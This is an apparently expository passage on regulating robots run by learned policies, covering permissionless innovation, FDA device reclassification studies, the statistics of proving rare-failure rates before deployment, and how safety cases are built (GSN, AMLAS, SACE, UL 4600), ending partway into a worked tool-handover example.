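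Some errors appear only when a robot acts, but a person can be ready to take over. Abdullahi reports that remote operators will partly control 1X's first home robots, which lets the company gather data from many homes before the robot can do everything alone. Each time an operator steps in, the maker learns of an error that might have hurt someone. Supervision costs more than letting the robot run unattended, and it depends on the operator noticing errors in time. China's training grounds are also a limited form of deployment, since they are workplaces rather than homes.

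Supporters of deployment-first are right that supervision works less well for very rare faults, because a few dozen robots with operators may never run long enough for one to appear. But a large fleet can injure many people before the maker fixes the fault. Suppose a fault injures someone once in every 100,000 hours of operation, and each robot works ten hours a day. A fleet of 10,000 robots would injure one person a day on average. If the maker needs 30 days to find the cause and fix it, about 30 more people would be hurt. A fleet of 100 would take about 100 days to injure its first person, and the maker would probably fix the fault before it injured a second.

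The large fleet reveals the fault sooner only because it injures people faster. The maker could stop all 10,000 robots after the first injury, but only if it heard of the injury and recognised that the policy caused it. This is a reason to add robots in steps, with enough time at each step for faults to appear and for the maker to repair them.

While the maker learns, some of the risk also falls on people who never agreed to it. Buyers who have read Jang's message have accepted some mistakes, but their visiting grandchildren and the people who deliver their parcels have not. Unlike volunteers in a medical trial, these bystanders have no chance to read a consent form and decline.

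Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because people impose risks on strangers all the time. Other road users never agreed to share the road with an 18-year-old who passed the driving test last week. Koopman, who discusses this example, notes that young drivers are a small share of all drivers and become much safer within a few years. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could be more dangerous for a long time. Copies of a learned policy can create this situation, since all the robots in a fleet may be equally inexperienced and behave the same way. It is more workable to require that the maker's learning not noticeably raise the risk to bystanders, which in the early months usually means operators, low speeds and few robots.

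### Permissionless innovation and the Collingridge dilemma

Unlike the previous two arguments, Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation" is against rules as such, at least when they apply in advance. He opposes the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that governments should hold back an innovation until its developers prove that it will not cause harm. He argues that if governments base policy on imagined worst cases, the best cases will never happen either, and people will get fewer services, lower quality and higher prices.

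Thierer also argues that people have usually adapted to disruptive technologies by developing new habits, social norms or technical fixes, and that they could do so only because they had access to the technology. Rules written before then rest on guesses about how people will use it. His examples of officials obstructing useful products include the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft, and the order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that made 23andMe stop marketing its $99 home genetic test. The taxi case is more worrying for new firms, because the old rules protected the companies that already had licences.

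Adaptation is a good answer to harms that people can notice and undo. A family can learn to keep the cat away from a cleaning robot, but if the robot scalds a child, changing how they use it won't undo the injury. A pre-deployment safety requirement can also be much less strict than the principle Thierer attacks.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

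Both camps can use it. Supporters of deployment-first stress the first half, in which regulators write rules for problems they don't understand, while supporters of safety-first stress the second. Fiorillo's testimony describes how a robot becomes entrenched, although he offers this as a reason to hurry. Once one robot platform leads the market, he says, developers write new applications for it and its lead grows. If that platform turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its customers will find it hard to switch.

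Collingridge advised favouring choices that remain easy to reverse. Some parts of a robot deployment are harder to reverse than others. A maker can replace a learned policy overnight with a software update, but a hospital that dismissed its night porters when the delivery carts arrived can't replace them that quickly, so it will be reluctant to switch off a faulty cart. Keeping some porters on for the first year would cost money, but it would leave the hospital free to act on what it learned about the carts.

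Industry advocates' recent statements to Congress have focused on who should make the rules. According to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, Thierer asked a House subcommittee in September 2025 for a clear national AI policy to address the patchwork of state laws. In June 2026, Fiorillo asked for a "risk-based national framework" that would override state law on safety standards, testing and commercial deployment. Such a framework could itself include safety gates.

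### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Researchers can measure whether gates slow innovation, and medical devices offer some of the best evidence. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of most Class III devices, the riskiest, must submit clinical evidence before sale. Makers of Class II devices generally show that their devices are substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. Most makers of Class I devices only have to register. In a survey of 204 firms, respondents put their average costs at $75 million for the Class III route and $24 million for the Class II route, although most of the firms were at an early stage.

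The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class, which has lighter rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 types moved from Class III to Class II, such as soft contact lenses, and 56 moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. For each type, Rogers compared the change in patents, new firms, prices and injuries with the change over the same years in similar types that the FDA had not moved. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the difference between them afterwards is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the lighter rules.

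| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up 140% or more | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | Up 600% (FDA submissions) | Up 72% (patent data) |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, deaths possibly down 40–70% |

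Some of the percentages are increases from very small numbers. The 600% rise in new firms, for example, is from about one firm per device type every ten years to about seven. The 32% fall in prices is less certain, because the drop was less than half as large when professional medical coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures. Still, the results offer Thierer's supporters a good deal of evidence, because they show that heavy review had been keeping newcomers out. When the FDA moved a device type out of Class III, submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least regulatory experience and by about 50% among the most experienced.

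Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that pioneers with a new kind of high-risk device spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in FDA approval than the firms that followed them. Stern estimates that this delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* adds that the pioneer loses 16–21% of the time it could expect to have the market to itself, and that small developers are less likely to go first.

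Approval times in Stern's data had little to do with how new the technology was. Part of the delay seems to come from uncertainty about what the regulator wants, and Stern suggests that timely guidance would reduce it. A robotics regulator could reduce such delays by publishing its tests before the first firm applies, which would help small firms without lowering the standard. Longer patent-like protection could also compensate makers for the wait. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of EU device rules, describes an economic model in which three extra years of this protection for the riskiest devices raise development effort for the EU market by about 13%. The review also notes that, until 2026, the claim that EU rules slow innovation rested largely on manufacturers' self-reports.

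### Why injuries fell

Surprisingly, Rogers found that reported injuries fell after the FDA moved devices to Class I, its least regulated class. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could cite FDA clearance as a substantial defence when injured patients sued. A maker whose device moved to Class I lost this defence and so had more reason to prevent injuries. After the move, a device type was roughly twice as likely to have at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year.

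Two further findings support this explanation. First, safety improved more at large firms than at small ones, as Shavell's model would predict. Among small firms, the share of injury claims that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. Second, Rogers found no detectable change in the safety of a group of devices that the FDA deregulated in 2015, whose makers had no legal protection to lose.

The move from Class III to Class II left the legal protection in place. Injuries did not clearly change after that move, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out harm, and Rogers's preferred estimate suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. Most of the analysis counts injury reports per year rather than per use, so a device that became more popular could look more dangerous. Rogers could correct for this in 15 of the types that moved to Class I, and the decline remained after the correction. Too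 few of the types that moved from Class III to Class II had the necessary data.

The FDA also chose which devices to move, and it chose those with good records for their class, so the results apply to comparatively safe, established products. Rogers makes this point and tests it by comparing older and newer device types. Older types fared better after the rules were relaxed. On the fitted trend, a move out of Class III stops raising serious injuries as a share of all reports when the device type is about 30 years old. For a move out of Class II, the age is about 63 years. These ages are rough. With a different measure of injuries, the trend was only marginally significant for moves out of Class III and indistinguishable from zero for moves out of Class II.

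Strict testing can also benefit the people who buy devices. It delays a product and raises its cost, but it also shows doctors which products work. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared the United States with the EU, where the requirements were lighter, and estimated the value of each effect. They could not distinguish the US policy from the best possible one, and they concluded that the EU could gain from more testing. They studied high-risk heart devices, so their findings do not contradict Rogers. Together the studies favour strict review for risky new products and lighter review for familiar, safer ones.

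### Applying the device evidence to robots

Robots run by learned policies are on the unfamiliar side of that line, decades short of even the lower of Rogers's two ages. The 30-year figure shouldn't be used as a waiting period for robots, because a large fleet gathers experience much faster than a hip implant does. Age matters because it gives engineers time to discover how a product fails and to write standards that guard against those failures. Retraining complicates this, because a robot that has been on sale for ten years may be running a month-old policy.

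Robot makers also cannot expect the fall in injuries that followed the move to Class I. Injuries fell because device makers lost legal protection from liability, and most robot makers have no approval that could give them such protection. Leaving robots without a required approval before deployment would therefore not add to their makers' liability. The devices of 2015 are a closer match. Their safety did not improve, but it did not get worse either, which counts in favour of light rules for simple, well-understood robots.

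It is also unclear how well lawsuits would work. Barez (2026) observes in *AI robots can go rogue* that courts have not yet tested product liability on AI-powered robots, and that an injury might be the fault of the user, the manufacturer or the company that trained the model. Barez expects market pressure to favour fast deployment over careful engineering until regulators settle who is liable, and wants a safety framework in place before the robots reach hospitals and homes. Many robot makers are also start-ups, the kind of firm whose safety improved least in Rogers's data. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would check their work.

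The studies are weaker evidence of what would happen if a government introduced an approval requirement where none existed. Rogers studied established products under rules already in force. Stern studied firms that had chosen to go through approval despite its cost, so Stern's approval times exclude firms that gave up beforehand. A first approval requirement for robots could therefore discourage more start-ups than these figures suggest. Or it could help them, if hospitals that distrust an unknown company would buy from it once an independent body had approved its robot.

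A regulator could limit the delay by requiring different evidence for different parts of a robot. The brakes and drawer lock of a hospital's medicine cart are familiar technology that fails in known ways, so the manufacturer's own tests against a published standard may well be enough for them. The control policy that steers the cart around patients has no comparable history, and the device studies give no reason to exempt it from independent review.

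## How much can be shown before a robot is deployed?

An assessor reviewing a learned policy wants to know how often it will hurt someone. The most direct way to find out is to run the robot many times and count its failures. This works for frequent failures, but measuring rare and severe ones would take years of testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has a probability *r* of failing in any hour, whatever happened in the hours before. Its chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is

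*(1 − r)ⁿ*,

which is close to *e^(−rn)* when *r* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a robot failing at rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of producing it. Since *e⁻³* is about 0.05, *rn* must be about 3, so

*n ≈ 3/r*.

By the same formula, *n* clean hours cannot support a claim of a failure rate below about *3/n*.

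A perfect score in a small test is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 may have a true success rate as low as 83.2%. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests a way of generating robot policies automatically, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%. A robot that drops one plate in seven has about a 5% chance of carrying 20 in a row without dropping any. A developer who filmed 20 attempts at carrying 20 plates would probably get at least one flawless video.

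### Road deaths and home robots

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered a similar distance, but in commercial service.

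Showing that the cars are slightly better than people takes far more driving, because the tester has to distinguish two similar numbers. Suppose the cars really cause 20% fewer deaths. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Chance alone can easily move the second figure by six or seven, so even this distance gives only an even chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80% chance, the formula is

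*n = c × (2.49 / (r − c))²*,

where *r* is the human death rate per mile and *c* is the cars' rate. The answer is 11 billion miles. If the improvement is only 5%, the gap *r − c* is a quarter as large and the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
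| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Household robots have no comparable human benchmark, so a government might instead set a limit of, say, one serious injury per million hours of use. To show that its robots meet that limit, the maker would need about 3 million hours of use without a serious injury. With 1,000 robots working eight hours a day, this would take 375 days. One serious injury during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 600 days.

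This limit is not especially strict. Robots that only just met it would seriously injure about 290 people a year if they worked eight hours a day in 100,000 homes. Yet even a robot twice as safe as required would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 3 million hours without a serious injury.

The calculation also assumes that each hour is an independent test, but a robot that spends a year in one flat encounters the same furniture every day. Suppose one home in 2,000 has a kind of glass table that the robot cannot detect. A trial in 1,000 homes has a 61% chance of including no such table, and running the trial for longer in those homes would not reveal the problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses a related problem with a model in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails.

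A trial in customers' homes is also already a deployment.

### What 50,000 miles can show

California requires most makers of driverless cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying them. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the state as the only one with a mileage requirement.

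By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the car crashes less than once in about 17,000 miles. That limit is about 30 times the human rate of reported crashes, and the test provides almost no information about the death rate. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have a 39% chance of driving that far without a crash.

A mileage rule can expose a car that cannot cope with ordinary streets, and it gives officials some real driving data to examine. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the department regards 50,000 miles as enough experience to apply, a figure it based on the mileage of earlier successful applicants. It does not treat the mileage as proof of safety and will not rely on it alone.

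### Counting lesser events

One way to shorten the test is to count something more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and air bags will still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and that 100 cars could cover the required million or so miles in a year.

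This assumes the ratio of crashes to deaths stays roughly the same. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the minor bumps that human drivers have in car parks, yet occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while travelling at full speed. For a home robot, light knocks may help predict crushing injuries, but not how often the robot will hand someone the wrong medicine.

A poor indicator can also distort what developers work on. For years, companies in California reported disengagements, the times when a test car stopped driving itself. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that treating disengagements as a measure of safety encourages companies to reduce them instead of reducing danger. San Francisco's transport authority, SFCTA (2025), wanted the new rules to include disengagement rates, along with rates of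 collisions, injuries and deaths. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped disengagement reports because they included routine and precautionary stops. Companies must now report failures of the driving system instead.

A safety assessment also depends on how much detail the log records. A runtime monitor can err by braking when there is no danger or by failing to brake when there is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example with four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of each kind. A log that recorded only "four failures" could equally describe four missed hazards. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously. It is also hard to tell whether the monitor was right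 to brake, because braking changes what happens next. Someone has to reconstruct what the robot would otherwise have done, usually in a simulation.

### Simulation and better use of trials

A simulator can run millions of hours without endangering anyone, and it can concentrate on rare, dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs in front of a delivery robot once in 10,000 trips. The developer includes that moment in every simulated run and finds that the robot hits the child in one run out of 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one such collision in 10 million trips, which is too rare to measure on a pavement before deployment.

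Both figures have to be right, however. If the real robot's camera works less well in low sun than the simulated one, the robot might hit the child once in 100 encounters, and the estimate would be ten times too low. Developers can check a simulator against real trials, but checking it on rare failures takes many real encounters, which the simulator was meant to avoid.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents a way to test robots with an imperfect simulator. Researchers run some tests both in reality and in simulation, measure the average difference, and use it to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that this kind of pairing reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter if the two sets of results agree closely, and not at all if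 they are unrelated. The correction also can't account for a failure that never occurs in the real trials.

Other recent methods get more information from each trial. A tester can score how far the robot got with a task instead of recording only success or failure. In one comparison that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes, this meant that 18 trials, instead of 80, were enough to tell two policies apart. A tester can also check the results after every trial and stop once the answer is clear, without raising the overall chance of a false conclusion. *Physical AI* reports that one such test needed up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines early stopping with graded scores. These methods can show whether a retrained policy has become clumsier, but they help much less with an injury that happens once in a million hours, because it will almost certainly not occur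 in a few dozen trials.

Researchers also try to make robots stop when a planned action looks risky. In *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), a second model scores each action for danger, and the developers use labelled examples to decide which scores are too high. The method gives a statistical guarantee on the rate of unsafe actions, but with n labelled examples the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million takes about a million examples.

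### Starting from prior evidence

The rule of three leaves out what the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a starting probability, which the assessor updates as results come in. But a detailed starting assumption can determine the answer when the test produces few or no failures.

Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and later researchers developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, for software such as nuclear protection systems. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". The method then uses the least favourable set of detailed assumptions consistent with that belief.

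Let *g* be the failure rate that the designers aimed for, *q* the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it, and *r* the higher rate that the test has to rule out. After a test without failures, the result that Zhao and colleagues derive reduces approximately to

*n = ln(19(1 − q)/q) / (r − g)*

for 95% confidence. In the least favourable case, a robot that misses its goal fails only slightly more often than *r*, which makes it hardest to detect. For cars designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, a prior confidence of 90% cuts the 275 million miles to 69 million, while a prior confidence of 10% raises it to 476 million.

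Applied to the home robot, again with a design goal 100 times stricter than the limit, the formula gives these figures.

| Prior confidence | Injury-free hours needed | Days for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 649 |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 372 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 94 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. In the last row, the assessor is already 95% confident and needs no test. A maker could justify a starting confidence of 90% that a robot will meet a collision limit if a simple, independent braking system enforced it. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence because engineers can verify such systems by conventional methods. But no similar system can recognise that a snack contains peanuts. Zhao and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem how to justify enough prior confidence for the reliability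 people now want from driverless cars.

### Approving fewer situations

A maker can also ask for approval in a narrower operational design domain. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates the chance of failure separately for each kind of situation, using tests, field data and near misses. An assessor could use such estimates to approve a hospital cart for the main corridors but not the crowded entrance hall.

This removes known difficulties, but the rule of three still applies. If the limit is still one serious injury per million hours, the cart needs 3 million hours in the corridors without a serious injury. Splitting a trial among ten situations leaves only part of the evidence for each.

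A narrow domain reduces the testing needed most when it makes failures less harmful, so that the assessor can accept more of them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles that regularly inspect offshore rigs. If one failure in 1,000 miles is tolerable, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough when there is also strong prior evidence. Without that evidence, the distance is two to three times as long. The robot must also stay within its domain, so it must either recognise the boundary or be stopped by a physical barrier, such as a locked door.

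### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the tested robot is the one people will use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, told California that developers update software continually during testing, sometimes several times a day.

Suppose the home-robot maker retrains its policy every 30 days during the year-long trial. Each version then runs for 240,000 hours, and a month without a serious injury supports a claim of less than one serious injury per 80,000 hours. That is 12.5 times weaker than the claim the whole trial was meant to support. Combining the months is reasonable only if each version was at least as safe as the last, which is part of what the trial should establish.

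Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data to forecast when the next disengagement would occur, and the adjusted forecasts worked fairly well. But they warn that a trend of steady improvement cannot give high confidence about the latest update, which may have made the system much worse without yet causing a failure.

After a change, assessors usually either count all the earlier evidence or discard it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of it to count when a car moves from winter to summer driving. They assume that an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer scenarios without one. The car's software stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. An assessor would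 probably find it harder to justify the same 90% for a retrained network. Weather records can show that summer has fewer wet roads, but there is no similar record of what retraining changed.

If the policy is replaced but the runtime monitor is unchanged, some of the evidence still applies. But the new policy may make different mistakes and create situations the monitor has never encountered.

### What "verified safety" can mean

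Before deployment, a maker can prove that a monitor's calculations will stop a robot in time under stated conditions. The maker can also measure how often the robot drops a plate or bumps into a chair, but usually can't measure the rate of serious injuries if the acceptable rate is one in millions of hours. A law that requires "verified safety" therefore has to specify which of these claims the maker must support.

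Supporters of deployment-first use the arithmetic to argue that demanding proof amounts to a ban. They would be right about a rule that required a measured death rate in advance, since Kalra and Paddock say that test-driving cannot demonstrate such a rate before release. Supporters of safety-first reply that an unknown injury rate is a reason to start with few robots.

The second argument fits the numbers better, because the rule of three also gives an upper limit on the harm to expect from the next stage. Suppose 100 home robots work eight hours a day for 100 days, or 80,000 hours, without seriously injuring anyone. At 95% confidence, the maker can expect no more than about three serious injuries in the next 80,000 hours, if the software and the homes are similar. Keeping the fleet at 100 robots spreads those hours over another 100 days, which leaves time to stop after the first injury.

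Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this approach, called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation justifies a limited further period. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use, with scheduled reviews so that regulators can change the safety requirements as evidence accumulates. A safety gate built this way would require proof that the brakes work and test results for common failures before the first robot enters a home, and would then limit the size of the fleet according to its safety record.

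## What is a safety case, and how is one built for a learned policy?

A safety case is a single document that states what a robot's maker claims about the robot's safety, presents the evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Before deployment, that evidence may include a proof about the brakes, a few thousand trials and some months of supervised use. None of these shows by itself that the robot is safe enough, and an assessor who received them as separate reports would have to guess how they fit together.

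### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a robot hands tools to mechanics in a workshop. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and a learned policy controls both. The maker's main claim is that the robot is safe enough to hand a listed set of tools to trained mechanics at six benches. The context defines the terms of the claim, such as which tools are on the list and what counts as safe enough. The evidence might include brake tests, code reviews and trial records.

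The argument connects the evidence to the claim. A report that the arm stopped within 0.2 seconds in 500 tests means little until someone explains why 0.2 seconds is fast enough and why the test conditions resemble those in the workshop. The case also lists its assumptions, statements it relies on without proof, such as that visitors stay behind a painted line. If visitors start crossing the line, the maker can trace which claims depended on that assumption.

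Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, four years after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people. The public inquiry wanted operators to show that they had found and controlled their own hazards, instead of only following detailed rules. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) credits Kelly with developing the modern form in the late 1990s, and uses the term "implicit safety case" for reasoning that nobody has written down. Any decision to deploy a robot rests on some reasoning about safety, and other people can check it only if the maker writes it down.

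*ACCESS* (2024), which presents a method for designing systems around a safety case, lists aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence as industries where certification increasingly requires one. Support varies within aviation. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that calls them the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous aircraft, but notes that the EU's aviation safety agency did not mention them in its guidance on machine learning.

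Safety cases suit new technology because a maker can use one to justify a design that detailed rules don't yet cover. But they also have the maker argue for its own product.

### Drawing the argument

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and in ordinary prose readers easily lose track of which test supports which claim. Many engineers therefore draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Each claim, called a goal, goes in a rectangle, with the main claim at the top. An arrow leads down from the main claim to a parallelogram containing the strategy for dividing it into smaller claims (for example, "consider each hazard in turn"). The smaller claims go in rectangles below. The engineer keeps dividing them until evidence, which goes in a circle, can support each one directly.

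Rounded boxes at the side hold the context, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a claim means the engineer has not yet supported it. A small black square marks a point that needs a further argument about confidence, such as why anyone should believe the list of hazards is complete.

Engineers can also reuse the structure of a good argument by using a safety case pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the system, its hazards and its evidence. Patterns save work and help engineers remember claims they might have forgotten, but a filled-in pattern may still contain a bad argument. The diagram shows which test is meant to support a claim, but the reader has to judge whether the test is good enough.

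### Building a case for the learned part

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine learning, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, each with its own GSN pattern, and one of the guidance's main examples is a pedestrian detector for a driverless car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

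The first stage is scoping, in which engineers decide which of the whole car's safety requirements depend on the learned component. In the example, the detector must detect pedestrians on or near a crossing and locate them correctly when the car is 50 metres away. If another sensor or a human driver guards against the same accident, the engineers can set less strict requirements for the detector. However, they have to allow for automation bias, which is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine.

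In the requirements stage, the team turns phrases such as "correct position" into measurable requirements. The detector might have to notice people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and place them within 5 pixels of their true position, across a stated range of lighting and in any pose. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, but an overall score can hide that difference. The team therefore uses expert judgment or simulations to check whether a detector that met all the numbers would make the car safe.

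The third stage covers data. The examples must resemble the place where the system will be used, cover the variety of conditions there, have accurate labels and include enough of each important case. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction produce 16,856 combinations. A team will rarely have images of them all, so it must record which are missing and explain why the gaps are acceptable. The team also sets aside verification data that the developers never see, because developers who know which image caused a failure can correct that one error and leave the general fault in place.

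During the learning stage, the developers train several candidate models, compare them on a separate set of test data and record why they chose one. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers then carry out the verification stage. They check every requirement at least once, concentrating on difficult conditions. They may use mathematical proof as well as tests, but the results have to relate to real-world conditions. For example, a proof that the detector's output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 gives an engineer little idea of how the detector will perform in rain.

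In the deployment stage, engineers install the model in the real system, test the two together and check during use that their assumptions still hold. If the team tested the detector only in daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control to a driver when it gets dark. The system should also tolerate some errors by the model. In one example, a detector that is right in 80% of video frames decides by majority over several frames. This helps less than it seems to, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and the detector may miss the same pedestrian in all of them. Engineers repeat the deployment stage for every update.

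AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A policy can also learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which leaves no such dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the datasets with a training plan, a test plan for the developers and a verification plan written by an independent team. The simulator has to meet the requirements that the data would otherwise meet, so it must reproduce real movement accurately and cover the conditions of use. The paper also sets requirements for whole sequences of actions, because a single movement is hard to call safe or unsafe by itself.

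Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A third requirement gives a probability of 0.1 for collisions, which apparently means that one mission in ten may end in a collision. An engineer could therefore follow the method faithfully and still produce a dangerous robot, because the method organises evidence that a component meets its requirements but assumes that those requirements are strict enough.

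A policy trained on recordings of people steering a robot has features of both kinds of learning. Engineers can inspect the recordings as they would any dataset, but the policy's own movements determine what its camera captures next, so testers also have to run complete handovers.

### The whole robot

A companion method from York, SACE, covers the complete system. The latest version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), begins with the operational design domain, which needs enough detail to support the safety case. For an office robot, listing only "doors" is inadequate, because some sensors cannot detect glass doors.

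The engineers then look for hazardous decisions. They describe each hazardous scenario by what the robot is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision that would be dangerous in that state. In one scenario, the workshop robot is holding out a knife, the mechanic has looked away, and the robot lets go. The engineers write safety requirements for the whole robot to address these scenarios, then divide the requirements among its parts. At each level, they check whether the design has introduced new ways to fail. They can also define a smaller domain for use after a fault, for example one with a lower speed limit if the long-range sensors stop working.

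SACE devotes a whole stage to what happens when the robot leaves its domain. The robot has to recognise the boundary in time, cross it safely and then follow a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible while it is outside. Handing control to a person is one option, but it can be slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver who takes over from an autonomous car needs about 35 seconds to steady the steering. A mechanic could not take over a moving arm in time either, so the workshop robot would do better to put the tool on the nearest clear surface and fold its arm.

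The method covers only work done before deployment, and only one robot at a time. It assumes that "sufficiently safe" is already defined, and leaves that definition to separate guidance.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles, was first published in 2020 and continues to apply after deployment. It prescribes what a safety case must contain, including the hazards and design questions developers must address, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* explains that the standard attaches safety performance indicators to parts of the case, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. If the maker of the workshop robot claims that it hands over a knife blade-first less than once in 10,000 handovers,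 the maker has to keep counting after deployment. If the rate rises above that limit, the claim is false, and so is any larger claim that depends on it.

### A worked example: handing over a tool

The top claim in the workshop robot's safety case is the one about trained mechanics at six benches. The context defines "safe enough" as keeping every contact below the published pressure limits and presenting the blade first in fewer than one in 10,000 knife handovers. The strategy is to consider each hazardous scenario in turn. Two of the resulting sub-claims show how evidence for conventional parts differs from evidence for learned ones.

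One sub-claim is that the arm cannot press dangerously hard on a mechanic, whatever the policy commands. This depends on a separate safety controller, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second when someone is near and stops it if the contact force reaches 50 newtons. The evidence is a line-by-line review of the controller's program, stopping tests with the heaviest tool, tests with sensors unplugged, and pressure measurements on a dummy hand. Engineers can add a mathematical proof, as *ACCESS* does for the safety controller of an underwater robot.

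The sub-claim could still be false. Suppose the testers measured the pressure with an empty gripper, whose padding touches the hand over 5 square centimetres. A force of 50 newtons then produces 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the gripper is holding a screwdriver with a tip of 0.05 square centimetres, the same force produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, and the robot stabs someone even though the controller worked as designed.

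The other sub-claim is that the robot presents a knife handle first and lets go only when the mechanic is holding it. This depends on the learned policy. Following AMLAS, the maker would define "handle first" as a range of angles, check that the training recordings include every knife on the list, and give the final tests to an independent team. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free handovers. At two a minute, that is 250 hours of testing, which is feasible. Much of the testing could use a dummy hand, but the safety case would then also need an argument that the policy treats the dummy as it treats a person.

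| Sub-claim | Doubt that would defeat it | Evidence that could remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
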